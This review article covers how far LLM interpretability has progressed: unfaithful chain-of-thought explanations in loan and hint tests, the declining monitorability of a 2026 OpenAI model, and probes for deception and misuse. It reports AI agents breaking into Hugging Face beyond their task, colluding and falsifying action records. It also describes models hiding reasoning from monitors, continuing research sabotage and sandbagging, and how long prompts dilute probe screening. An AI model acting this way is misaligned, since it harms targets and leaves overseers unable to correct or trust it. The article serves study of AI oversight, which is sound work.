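# Explainability of large language models: how far research has progressed and whether deployment should wait for it

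## What it means to explain a language model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Its developers set up a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, and run a training procedure that adjusts the numbers until the predictions fit an enormous body of text. The developers do not write the rules behind the predictions, and they cannot fully account for how the finished model summarises a contract, writes software or assesses a loan application. Explainability is the degree to which people can get a true and usable account of why a model did what it did. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model in order to produce such accounts.

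Anyone deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether people understand it well enough for a given use and, if not, whether the release should wait. The answer depends as much on the use as on the model. A poor explanation of how a model drafts party invitations does little harm, but an applicant may lose a house if a bank's model recommends refusing a mortgage. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, by Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, gives mortgage assessment as a case where the law requires an explanation and so rules out opaque models.

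### From an application to a recommendation

The model first splits the application into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe two operations in each layer. An attention block gathers information from earlier tokens, so that the numbers at the end of the application can take in the income stated near the top. A feed-forward block then transforms each token's numbers separately. Neither block overwrites what was there. Each adds its result to a running total for the token, which researchers call the residual stream. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) puts the whole of layer *l* into one line, where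 *h* is the residual stream:

*h*ₗ = *h*ₗ₋₁ + attention output + feed-forward output

The model's activations are the numbers it computes as it runs, and they change each time it runs. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusted. They stay fixed between runs and determine what each block adds.

After the last layer, the model turns the residual stream at the final token into a score for every token in the vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token. It appends that token to the text and runs the computation again. Many models write out reasoning this way before they answer. This reasoning text is called the chain of thought, and each token in it becomes input for the tokens that follow.

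A model's answer can be as short as one letter. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) had Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small model from Google, assess synthetic mortgage applications. Both authors work at the Bank of England but write in their own names. They allowed the model only two tokens, A for approval and B for denial, and took whichever scored higher as the decision.

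### Why the numbers are not an explanation

Anyone who has the weights can record every step of that computation, but for a large model the record is huge. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model card of a Chinese system from July 2026, lists 2.8 trillion weights, 93 layers and a residual stream 7,168 numbers wide. Saving the residual stream after every layer would produce about 667,000 numbers for a single token of the mortgage application. The numbers have no labels, and a network may store more concepts than it has neurons by letting the concepts overlap, a hypothesis known as superposition.

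Neural networks are hard to explain only partly because of their size. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that researchers understand the short program that trains a network and can inspect its every weight and operation, yet cannot say how it tells a cat from a dog. They attribute this to the difficulty of compressing what the network has learned. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody knows a comparably short set of rules for Go. A network that plays Go well has learned a great many regularities, none of which accounts for most of its skill, so a summary short enough for a person to follow leaves out much of what makes the network good.

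That argument applies to whole networks, and single abilities can be simpler. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites a small network that learned to add numbers on a cycle, like hours on a clock. Researchers later worked out that the network used a compact method its developers had not built in. It added the numbers using Fourier transforms, a technique for handling waves, which no person would choose for the job.

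This is what developers mean when they call such systems "grown more than they are built", a phrase that Amodei credits to his colleague Chris Olah. A gardener chooses the species, the water and the trellis, but not the plant's exact shape. In a conventional loan program, an engineer could point to the line of code that rejects applicants above a certain level of debt, but nobody wrote such a line in a language model.

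Explaining the refusal therefore takes further work, and different people want different explanations. The applicant wants the reason for one output, meaning what in the application led to the refusal. The bank's engineers want the mechanism, meaning the procedure inside the model that turns applications of this type into approvals and refusals. The bank's managers and its regulators want assurance about what the model will do with applications it hasn't been tested on. A good answer to one of these requests may not answer the others.

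### The reason for one refusal

The bank could ask the model for its reasons or read its chain of thought, but either can omit something that influenced the decision. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave seven models synthetic loan applications in paired versions that differed in one respect, such as a sentence about the applicant's religion. In one pair, Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, rejected one version and approved the other although the finances were identical. The reasoning for the rejection described the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern, while the reasoning for the approval described the same ratio as a concern outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness. Neither text gave religion as a reason.

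In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the output. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, and give the example of a judge who relies on one when weighing a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. They argue that reading an explanation more carefully does not reveal whether it is faithful, because a person who could recognise the true process would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

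Whether an explanation helps people reach their goal is a separate quality, which Sun's *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls utility. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, even though the highlights would misrepresent how the model worked. An accurate explanation can also be unhelpful. Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021) describes a Microsoft Research experiment in which people estimated New York apartment prices using a statistical model. The model predicted poorly in unusual cases, such as an apartment with more bathrooms than bedrooms, and in those cases participants who could see its actual calculation deferred to it more than others did.

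No explanation short enough to read can be completely faithful, since it leaves out most of the computation. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to judge faithfulness by degree and ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular model and task. For the refused applicant, a reasonable standard is that the explanation may omit a lot, but nothing that would have reversed the decision.

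It is harder to establish whether religion reversed a given decision than the pair of responses suggests. Over 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped. This is good evidence of an average effect that the written reasoning mostly leaves out, but it does not show whether religion changed the decision for any one applicant. Arcuschin and colleagues collected a single response to each version, and a language model can give different outputs to identical inputs. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) raises this problem for tests of faithfulness in general. To find out whether religion changed one applicant's decision, the bank would have to run both versions of that application many times.

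### The mechanism behind refusals

If the repeated runs show that religion made the difference, the bank knows a cause of the refusal but not how the model gets from the mention of religion to a "no". Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that tries to find this out by working out the algorithms a trained network carries out. Between 2014 and 2020, its researchers studied image models. They found single neurons that responded to wheels or to cars, and traced how the wheel detectors fed the car detector. In 2021, as Amodei recounts, a group at the newly founded Anthropic began to apply the approach to language models.

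An explanation of a language model depends heavily on whether researchers observed the network or changed it. Tripathy and Buckmann, who did both, wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name, with one name typical of Black Americans and the other of White Americans. Gemma approved 27.13% of the applications with Black-associated names and 27.27% of those with White-associated names, a difference easily explained by chance. Inside the model, however, the average residual streams of the two groups moved steadily apart until the second-to-last layer, then almost converged.

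This observation doesn't show whether the difference affects the model's behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues warn that activations can correlate with a concept the network never uses, so an observed pattern is only a hypothesis until someone intervenes. Tripathy and Buckmann intervened by steering, which means changing activations on purpose to see whether behaviour changes as expected. They took the average difference between the groups, multiplied it by a chosen strength, and added it to the residual stream of 32 applications with White-associated names that Gemma had approved. In some middle layers, the strongest setting turned nearly all the approvals into refusals. Steering with differences between names from the same racial group reversed far fewer decisions, but those differences were also much smaller, so they changed the activations less at the same setting.

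The experiment shows that the network can convert this signal into a refusal, but not whether it ever does so in ordinary use. The strongest setting was 40 times the average difference, and the unmodified model treated the two groups alike. Pushing in the opposite direction, to turn refusals of Black-associated names into approvals, had little effect. The two researchers also could not trace the signal to individual components that a person could name, so their result links a cause to an effect but leaves much of the mechanism between them unexplained.

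### Assurance about untested cases

People can have confidence in a product without knowing a reason or a mechanism for what it does. Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine quoted by Stanford HAI, says that doctors do not fully know how most of the 4,900 drugs they routinely prescribe work and rely on trials instead. Shah thinks careful testing should be enough for many medical models too. He makes an exception for automated refusals of loans, jobs or bail, where he wants the law to require a causal explanation so that people can check whether the decision was fair.

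The mortgage experiments suggest another reason to treat loans with more caution. Gemma passed a test of 1,500 matched pairs, which is a decent trial. Tripathy and Buckmann then had a second language model search for instructions that would make Gemma approve fewer applicants with Black-associated names without lowering approvals for others. The most damaging instructions told Gemma to weigh an applicant's overall presentation, including their name. It then approved 37.6% of applicants with White-associated names and 10.0% of those with Black-associated names. The weakest of the search's four results produced a gap of less than two percentage points. Retraining also made approval rates unequal, even though it added only 5,888 adjustable numbers to a model with 12 billion.

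An honest bank would not make the changes that attacker chose, but banks do reword instructions and retrain models for their own purposes, and the original trial then no longer describes the product in use. Knowledge of mechanisms could add something here that more testing cannot. Sharkey and colleagues count a network as understood when people can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict what it will do, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical aims with it. The strongest assurance of this kind would be a mathematical proof that the model never behaves in some forbidden way across a whole range of inputs. In 2025 they judged such proofs for large general models to be well beyond what the field could do, but they thought narrower claims were more feasible, such as that a model contains no component concerned with a particular dangerous subject.

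### What counts as deployment

Deployment can range from a trial among the developer's own staff to a system that acts without supervision. In internal use, employees might run the loan model on old applications without its output reaching any customer. With limited access, a few selected banks would try it. General release makes the model available to anyone, through a hosted service or as downloadable weights. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as one that receives text through an interface and returns text by a hidden procedure, which may involve several models and extra processing. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the complete weights and enough code to run them.

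Whether a developer publishes a model's weights affects which explanations outsiders can look for. They can send paired loan applications to a closed model, as Arcuschin and colleagues did, because that method needs only inputs and outputs. They cannot steer the model, because steering requires access to its activations. Publishing the weights removes that restriction, but the developer gives up control over how the model is used. Moonshot AI first offered Kimi K3 through its own apps and API. In its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), it promised the weights by July 27 and said it needed the time for technical preparation. It published them that day for anyone to modify and run locally, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Moonshot can shut down its own service, but it cannot recall the copies.

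How much a model can do without human approval is separate from how many people can use it. A loan officer may review the model's recommendation and overrule it, or the bank may let the model collect the documents, judge them and send the refusal itself. Greater autonomy adds steps that need explaining. *MortarBench* (2026), a benchmark of language models as mortgage agents, includes a task of identifying deposits of possibly foreign origin in an applicant's bank statement. Seven models flagged deposits from senders with English names in 15.7% of cases, and deposits from senders with non-English names far more often. If a refusal rested on such a flag, a faithful explanation of the final decision alone would not reveal the error in the flagging step.

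## Whether a model's written reasoning explains its answer

A bank that wants to know why its model refused an applicant can start by reading what the model wrote before it answered. This is the easiest explanation to get, because it requires no access to the weights and no special tools. But the text can leave out a cause. In the loan experiments, religion sometimes changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision, and the reasoning rarely mentioned it. On harder tasks, there is good reason to expect the text to contain much of what produced the answer.

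### Why written steps can matter

A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps of a calculation it can do before it has to produce a token. For longer calculations, it has to write down intermediate results and build on them. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites research by Emmons and colleagues which found that the chain of thought becomes a necessary part of the computation on sufficiently difficult tasks. Someone who reads the chain of thought on such a task therefore sees some of the computation that produced the answer.

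There is no such assurance when the task is easy. Gemma approved or denied a mortgage in a single token, and a model that can do that can also write a paragraph of reasoning first that has no effect on its decision. Training does not necessarily prevent this. Developers produce reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a grader scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. If the grader scores only the final answer, omitting the real cause from the reasoning does not lower the score. Scoring the reasoning too would not reliably solve the problem, because it would favour reasoning that the grader rates highly, whether or not it is true.

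### The hint test

Jacovi and Goldberg argued that nobody can recognise a faithful explanation just by reading it, so researchers change something and observe the effect. Some edit the reasoning itself, as Lanham and colleagues did in 2023 when they cut models' chains of thought short and inserted mistakes into them. If the answer depends on the text, a mistake halfway through should make the answer wrong. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) recounts that models could still reach the correct answer. That result is hard to interpret, because a model may also correct the mistake without writing the correction down.

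The standard test edits the question instead. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question. The researcher adds a hint that points to D, for instance a remark that a professor favours D, and asks again. If the model still answers B, the hint had no visible effect and the researcher sets the case aside. If the model now answers D, the hint probably caused the change, and the researcher checks whether the reasoning mentions it. The score is a simple fraction:

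faithfulness = changed answers whose reasoning mentions the hint ÷ all answers that changed to match the hint

As with the paired loan applications, a careful experimenter repeats the runs to allow for answers that would have changed anyway.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied this test to two reasoning models, using six kinds of hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, and the rates depend on the choice of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which three reasoning models, including R1, were substantially more faithful than comparable models without reasoning training. That experiment used only hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with the user.

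A planted hint is also artificial, and a model might respond to it differently than to influences in ordinary use. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) therefore looked for unfaithful reasoning on standard questions without planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and whether it is shorter, but gives different arguments for each. An ordinary error could produce one such pair, but a consistent pattern suggests that the answer came before the argument. Reasoning models were again more faithful, though not entirely.

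A low score on any of these tests shows that a model's written reasoning can omit a cause of its answer. A high score is less informative, because the tests cover only the influences the researchers thought to look for. A bank whose model passed a test with professors' opinions could still miss the effect of religion on the model's answers.

### From explanation to monitoring

A safety team often needs to know only whether a model is misbehaving, and incomplete reasoning may be enough to reveal that. Researchers use the term "monitorability" for how well a monitor, usually a second language model, can work out what a model is doing from the evidence available. *Lie to Me* notes that a model can look faithful and still be hard to monitor if its reasoning leaves out the factors that matter.

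Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case for relying on a model's written reasoning in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper with 41 authors, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. Because current models reason in human language, developers can read the reasoning for signs of an intention to misbehave. The paper's subtitle calls this a "new and fragile opportunity", fragile because developers could lose it without meaning to. Changing the rewards used in reinforcement learning could make the text less informative, and a new architecture could let models do more of their reasoning in activations that never become words.

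*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) separates three ways monitoring can fail: the reasoning may lack information the monitor needs, it may contain that information in a form that is hard to follow, or it may be clear but the monitor draws the wrong conclusion. Missing information is the most serious of these, since a better monitor cannot recover information the model never wrote down.

### The decline in 2026

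OpenAI measured a substantial loss of monitorability in GPT-6 Astra, which it released on September 3, 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which Astra performs a task and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, monitors it. Sol judges, for example, whether a hint influenced Astra's answer, which steps Astra took to solve a mathematical problem, or whether Astra cheated on a coding task. OpenAI shows Sol only Astra's reasoning, only its actions and outputs, or everything. OpenAI scores Sol on both the real cases it catches and the innocent cases it clears, so flagging everything earns no credit.

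When the monitor saw only the reasoning, it did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Most of this gap came from missing information, because Astra wrote less than Sol and more often wrote almost nothing. The gap narrowed when Astra's reasoning was longer. In one coding test, Astra also described the same kind of shortcut in milder words than Sol did, which made its reasoning harder to interpret.

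Two tests are more troubling, because Astra did worse on them even when its reasoning was as long as Sol's. In both, OpenAI changed something in the task that shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning contained a justification that appeared unrelated to the change. The loan decisions showed the same pattern, and Astra is a much newer model. In the test involving patients' opinions on health questions, Astra's final answers acknowledged the influence more often than Sol's did, so they gave the monitor information that was missing from the reasoning.

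OpenAI also tested how well models can control their reasoning on request by adding instructions such as "use only lowercase letters" to ordinary test questions. Weak control is reassuring because a model that cannot shape its reasoning when a user asks probably cannot shape it to mislead a monitor either. In March 2026, the company published its results under the title *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. Six months later, however, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. When told not to think about a trivia question, Astra wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk and then answered correctly.

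Astra can also do far more with its reasoning switched off, including tasks that require an immediate numerical answer, which leaves no room to reason elsewhere in the output. OpenAI cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggesting that the length of task a model can manage without reasoning first may have grown about tenfold. This weakens the original argument for trusting the written reasoning, because fewer tasks now require the model to write down its steps.

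The cause is uncertain. OpenAI is fairly confident that its grading put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning, and it doubts that changes in architecture explain Astra's greater control. It found that control rose together with the ability to work without written reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) links that ability to lower perplexity, which means that a model predicts text better before any further training. If the link is causal, ordinary progress in prediction makes models' reasoning harder to monitor, even if developers make no mistakes. draganover adds that architecture can make monitoring harder still, and points to press reports that Astra is a looped transformer. Such a model sends each token through the same layers repeatedly, which allows more steps of computation before any text appears.

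Anthropic had reported a related problem in April with an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Its testers placed the model partway through a task that already contained small acts compromising research, and watched whether it carried on. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* reports that a later version did so in 7% of cases, against 3% for Claude Opus 4.6. When Preview carried on, its reasoning did not match its actions 65% of the time, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6, according to the blog post *Claude mythos system card*. The 65% applies only to a small share of all runs, but a monitor would be most useful in those runs. Anthropic also warned that the model's stronger reasoning within a single pass made it more plausible that it could think strategically without showing this in its text.

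Developers may be able to reverse some of this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that training explicitly for monitorability improved it across settings, both in models that had lost some and in models that had not. It is not yet known whether the gains survive further training. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that "our ability to rely on CoT [chain-of-thought] monitoring is progressively diminishing".

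### Reading the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. The episode shows how much investigators can learn when written reasoning is their main evidence. OpenAI had given the agents cybersecurity exercises, some of which were accidentally impossible, and had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model that most of them ran on as an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release.

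Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the exercises were scored, and much less to steal answers. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group find a way to cheat and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. A log of actions alone would have shown the break-in, but investigators would have had to guess its purpose, which matters for preventing a repetition.

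The evidence had serious limits. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some records of their actions. The cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but it could not rule out subtler ones. METR saw little sign of agents trying to alter their reasoning, which it thinks may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on it. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far too long for the three investigators to read, so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also driven about 5% of the agents in the incident. Sol made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively.

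The investigators also could not test their explanation. OpenAI had deactivated the prototype, so METR could not run it again with one circumstance changed, as the hint test requires. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, points out that neither METR's report nor OpenAI's mentions activations or interpretability. The stated motives are credible because they fit the agents' behaviour and recur across many transcripts, but they are still the agents' own accounts. They also don't explain where the behaviour came from. OpenAI found evidence that its training may have inadvertently reinforced some of it, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

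Reading the reasoning sooner might have stopped the attack. Henry quotes OpenAI's estimate that its current monitoring system, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The company made that estimate in hindsight, and the agents had discussed their plans openly. The estimate is a good argument for monitoring, but monitoring may not give the same warning when a model writes out less of its reasoning.

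### Written reasoning in a release decision

Incriminating reasoning is a strong reason to stop a release or investigate further, but clean reasoning is a much weaker reason to go ahead, especially if the model could have done the harmful thing without writing about it. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) describes what a developer would need before basing a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) on monitoring a model's written reasoning. Models would have to keep reasoning in text that a monitor can use, or a second model would have to translate their reasoning into such text. The developer would also have to show that the model could not cause a catastrophe without its chain of thought. Astra's results make both conditions harder to meet.

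OpenAI released Astra anyway. It regards the model's alignment (its disposition to behave as intended) as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer, and its tests found Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But if the monitor that raised those flags read the models' reasoning, part of the drop could be because Astra's reasoning reveals less. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting, and 50.6% at the maximum, Astra wrote that it was being tested. Partly for that reason, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests to be substantial evidence either way. A model can also recognise a test without writing that it has, and researchers try to detect this from its activations.

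Some of OpenAI's case does not depend on the written reasoning. The company found that a monitor could identify many highly destructive actions from the actions alone, and that Astra was easier to monitor this way than Sol. It also saw no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text, so misconduct that is long and difficult should still leave traces. Subtle misconduct that needs little reasoning is harder to detect. A model that deliberately underperforms on a safety test looks much like one that fails it, and the written reasoning would have been the best evidence for telling them apart. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) therefore calls for auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought.

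The bank's model can refuse an application without writing out any reasoning, because the decision is short. The model's chain of thought may help staff spot a misread payslip, but the bank shouldn't give it to the applicant as the reason without first checking it against repeated runs of matched applications. Written reasoning is a better guide to the decisions of a coding agent that works for hours, because the agent still has to write much of its reasoning down.

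## Finding concepts inside a model with probes and sparse autoencoders

A model computes activations whether or not it writes out its reasoning, so anyone with the weights can look for evidence in the activations. This is easiest when people can already name the property they are looking for. A bank might want to know whether its loan model picks up an applicant's religion, and a safety team might want to know whether a coding agent is deceiving its user. Each can train a probe, a small classifier that uses activations to estimate the probability that a chosen property is present. Finding concepts that nobody thought to list requires other tools, which have had a more troubled history.

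### How a probe works

A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, sums the results, adds a constant and converts the total into a probability:

*p* = sigmoid(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the activation, *w* is the list of weights, *b* is the constant, and sigmoid(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᶻ). Suppose an activation had only two numbers and the bank's religion probe had *w* = (1.5, −0.5) and *b* = −1. An application with *h* = (2, 1) gets a total of 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which the sigmoid turns into 0.82. An application with *h* = (0.5, 1) gets a total of −0.75, which becomes 0.32. If the bank sets the threshold at 0.5, the probe flags only the first application. A real probe does the same calculation with thousands of numbers.

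To train the probe, the bank runs labelled applications through the language model, whose weights stay fixed, and saves the activations. For each application, training compares the probe's output *p* with the label *y*, which is 1 if the application mentions religion and 0 if it doesn't, and changes *w* in proportion to (*y* − *p*) × *h*. If the first application doesn't mention religion, the error is −0.82. With a step size of 0.5, the weights move to (0.68, −0.91) and the constant to −1.41, and the output for that application falls from 0.82 to 0.28. Thousands of these corrections give a direction in the activations that separates applications that mention religion from those that don't.

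The bank then tests the probe on applications it kept out of training. It measures the share of true cases the probe catches and the share of other cases it flags by mistake. Raising the threshold lowers both. Researchers often summarise the trade-off as the AUC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen true case a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation.

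A probe with a high AUC may have learned to detect length instead of religion if the training applications that mentioned religion were also longer. Even if the probe does detect religion, this does not show that the model's decision depends on religion. The diverging activations in the mortgage experiment did not show this kind of dependence either.

### Probes for deception

Labelling is harder for deception than for religion, because a false statement is deceptive only if the model represented the truth. Researchers usually address this by instructing a model to lie. For *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, using simple instructions to be honest or dishonest and short role-plays. They then tested the probes on more realistic cases, such as a simulated trader that conceals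 insider trading. The AUC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat, the probe caught between 95% and 99% of the deceptive responses. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) notes that these probes often did better than methods that use only the text. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still judged that the probes did not perform well enough to be a robust defence.

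Larger models seem to be easier to probe. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had Llama and Qwen models argue for correct answers and for plausible but wrong answers to factual questions. Probes on models with 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance at telling the two apart, those on models above 7 billion reached 70–80% accuracy, and those on the reasoning versions exceeded 90%. The researchers also removed the direction a probe had found, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated the process. They found about 20 usable directions in a 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 in two larger ones, so there is apparently no single "lie signal" that a developer could monitor or delete.

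Probes can fail badly on kinds of deception that were missing from their training data. Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) assembled *Liars' Bench*, a set of 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open-weight models. The detectors they tested, including probes, systematically missed some types of lie, especially those that a reader could not identify from the transcript alone. Those are the lies for which developers most need access to the model's activations. To address this problem, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) proposes probes for particular kinds of deception, which would require developers to anticipate those kinds.

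Narrower targets may be easier to detect. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026) described probes for reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the letter of a task by cheating, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack were trying to do. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, built the probes from the difference between average activations on simple synthetic code examples with and without cheating. To check what this direction represented, its researchers searched internet text for the passages that activated it most. One was about computers that manufacturers had tuned to score well on a speed test. The company reports that its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases that monitors of the chain of thought miss. If that holds for newer models, probes could reveal some of what written reasoning no longer does.

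### Screening the users of deployed models

Commercial products already use probes, mostly to detect users who want help with an attack. The main advantage of probes is that they reuse numbers the model has already computed, which takes much less computation than having a second language model read every conversation. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes performed as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the protected model, while adding almost no computation.

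Google DeepMind used its research on probes to build the ones that now screen prompts to Gemini for cyberattacks. The research exposed a weakness that tests on short prompts would have hidden. A basic probe scores every token and averages the scores. Suppose an attacker puts a 200-token request that scores +10 per token inside 900,000 tokens of harmless code that score −1. The average is about −0.998, almost what the code would score alone. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained on short prompts and tested on prompts of this length, with results that bear out the arithmetic:

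| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 47.56% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, peak of a running average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 14.15% | 13.55% |
| Attention probe, peak over ten-token windows | 8.58% | 3.03% | 42.46% | 1.23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.58% | 6.06% | 20.65% | 0.7% |

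Using the highest token score instead of the average solves the dilution problem, but among a million harmless tokens, a few are likely to score high by chance. The linear probe that used the highest score flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Kramár and colleagues chose the probe in the third row, which learns how much weight to give each token within a short window. It missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as part of a story.

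They got their best results by combining methods. The probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones, about 8% of prompts, to a language model. The combination made fewer errors than either part alone, although the margins of error were wide. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), from Anthropic, suggests this is because probes and text classifiers tend to make different mistakes. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats, a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4 stopped almost as many attacks as a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more legitimate scientific requests. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have deployed systems that run a probe first, according to *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of january 2026* (2026).

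More training data and finer labels improve probes. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein et al., November 2026) describes a probe for Beam, a large model from Reflection AI. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and keeps a running memory of the conversation. The researchers trained it on over a million labelled passages, so it learned which part of a conversation was harmful. In the main test, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages and flagged 5.44% of harmless conversations. Kimi K3, reading the text and set to a similar false-alarm rate, caught 72.7%. These were fairly clear cases, because a language model assigned the labels and the researchers excluded passages on which its reasoning reached no definite verdict. On an outside collection of single requests, the probe caught 78.7%.

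When attacks are rare, even a probe with a low error rate can raise mostly false alarms. The Beam probe flagged only 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions. If 100 in a million sessions came from attackers, that rate would flag about 5,600 innocent sessions, so at least 98% of alarms would be false even if the probe caught every attacker. This is tolerable when an alarm triggers a closer look, but much less so when it cuts off a customer. A safety team would also need a deception probe to work on a model that was trying to evade detection, and Alfano and colleagues leave open how well theirs would.

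### Three concepts in two dimensions

A probe can find only the concepts its makers labeled. Sharkey and colleagues contrast probing with reverse engineering, in which researchers first break a network into parts and then work out what each part does. The obvious parts are neurons, the individual units in a feed-forward block, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Superposition would explain this, because overlapping features (the concepts a network stores) have to share neurons.

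Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks do this. They treat each concept as a direction in the space of activations. Two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles, which a network can read separately without error. To store a third concept, it can spread the three directions 120 degrees apart:

*d*₁ = (1, 0), *d*₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), *d*₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

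The network reads a concept's strength by taking the dot product of the activation with that concept's direction. If only the first concept is active, at strength 1, the activation is (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The −0.5 readings, equal to the cosine of 120 degrees, are interference, because the second and third concepts are absent and should read as zero. The network can remove this error with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and gives the correct readings of 1, 0 and 0.

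Superposition fails when concepts occur together. If the first two are both active, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings after the ReLU are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so each active concept appears at half strength. If all three are active, their directions cancel and the activation is (0, 0), the same as if none were. Superposition is therefore useful only when concepts are sparse, meaning rarely active. If each of the three is independently active 1% of the time, two or more coincide in about 1% of the cases where any is active, compared with 57% if each is active half the time.

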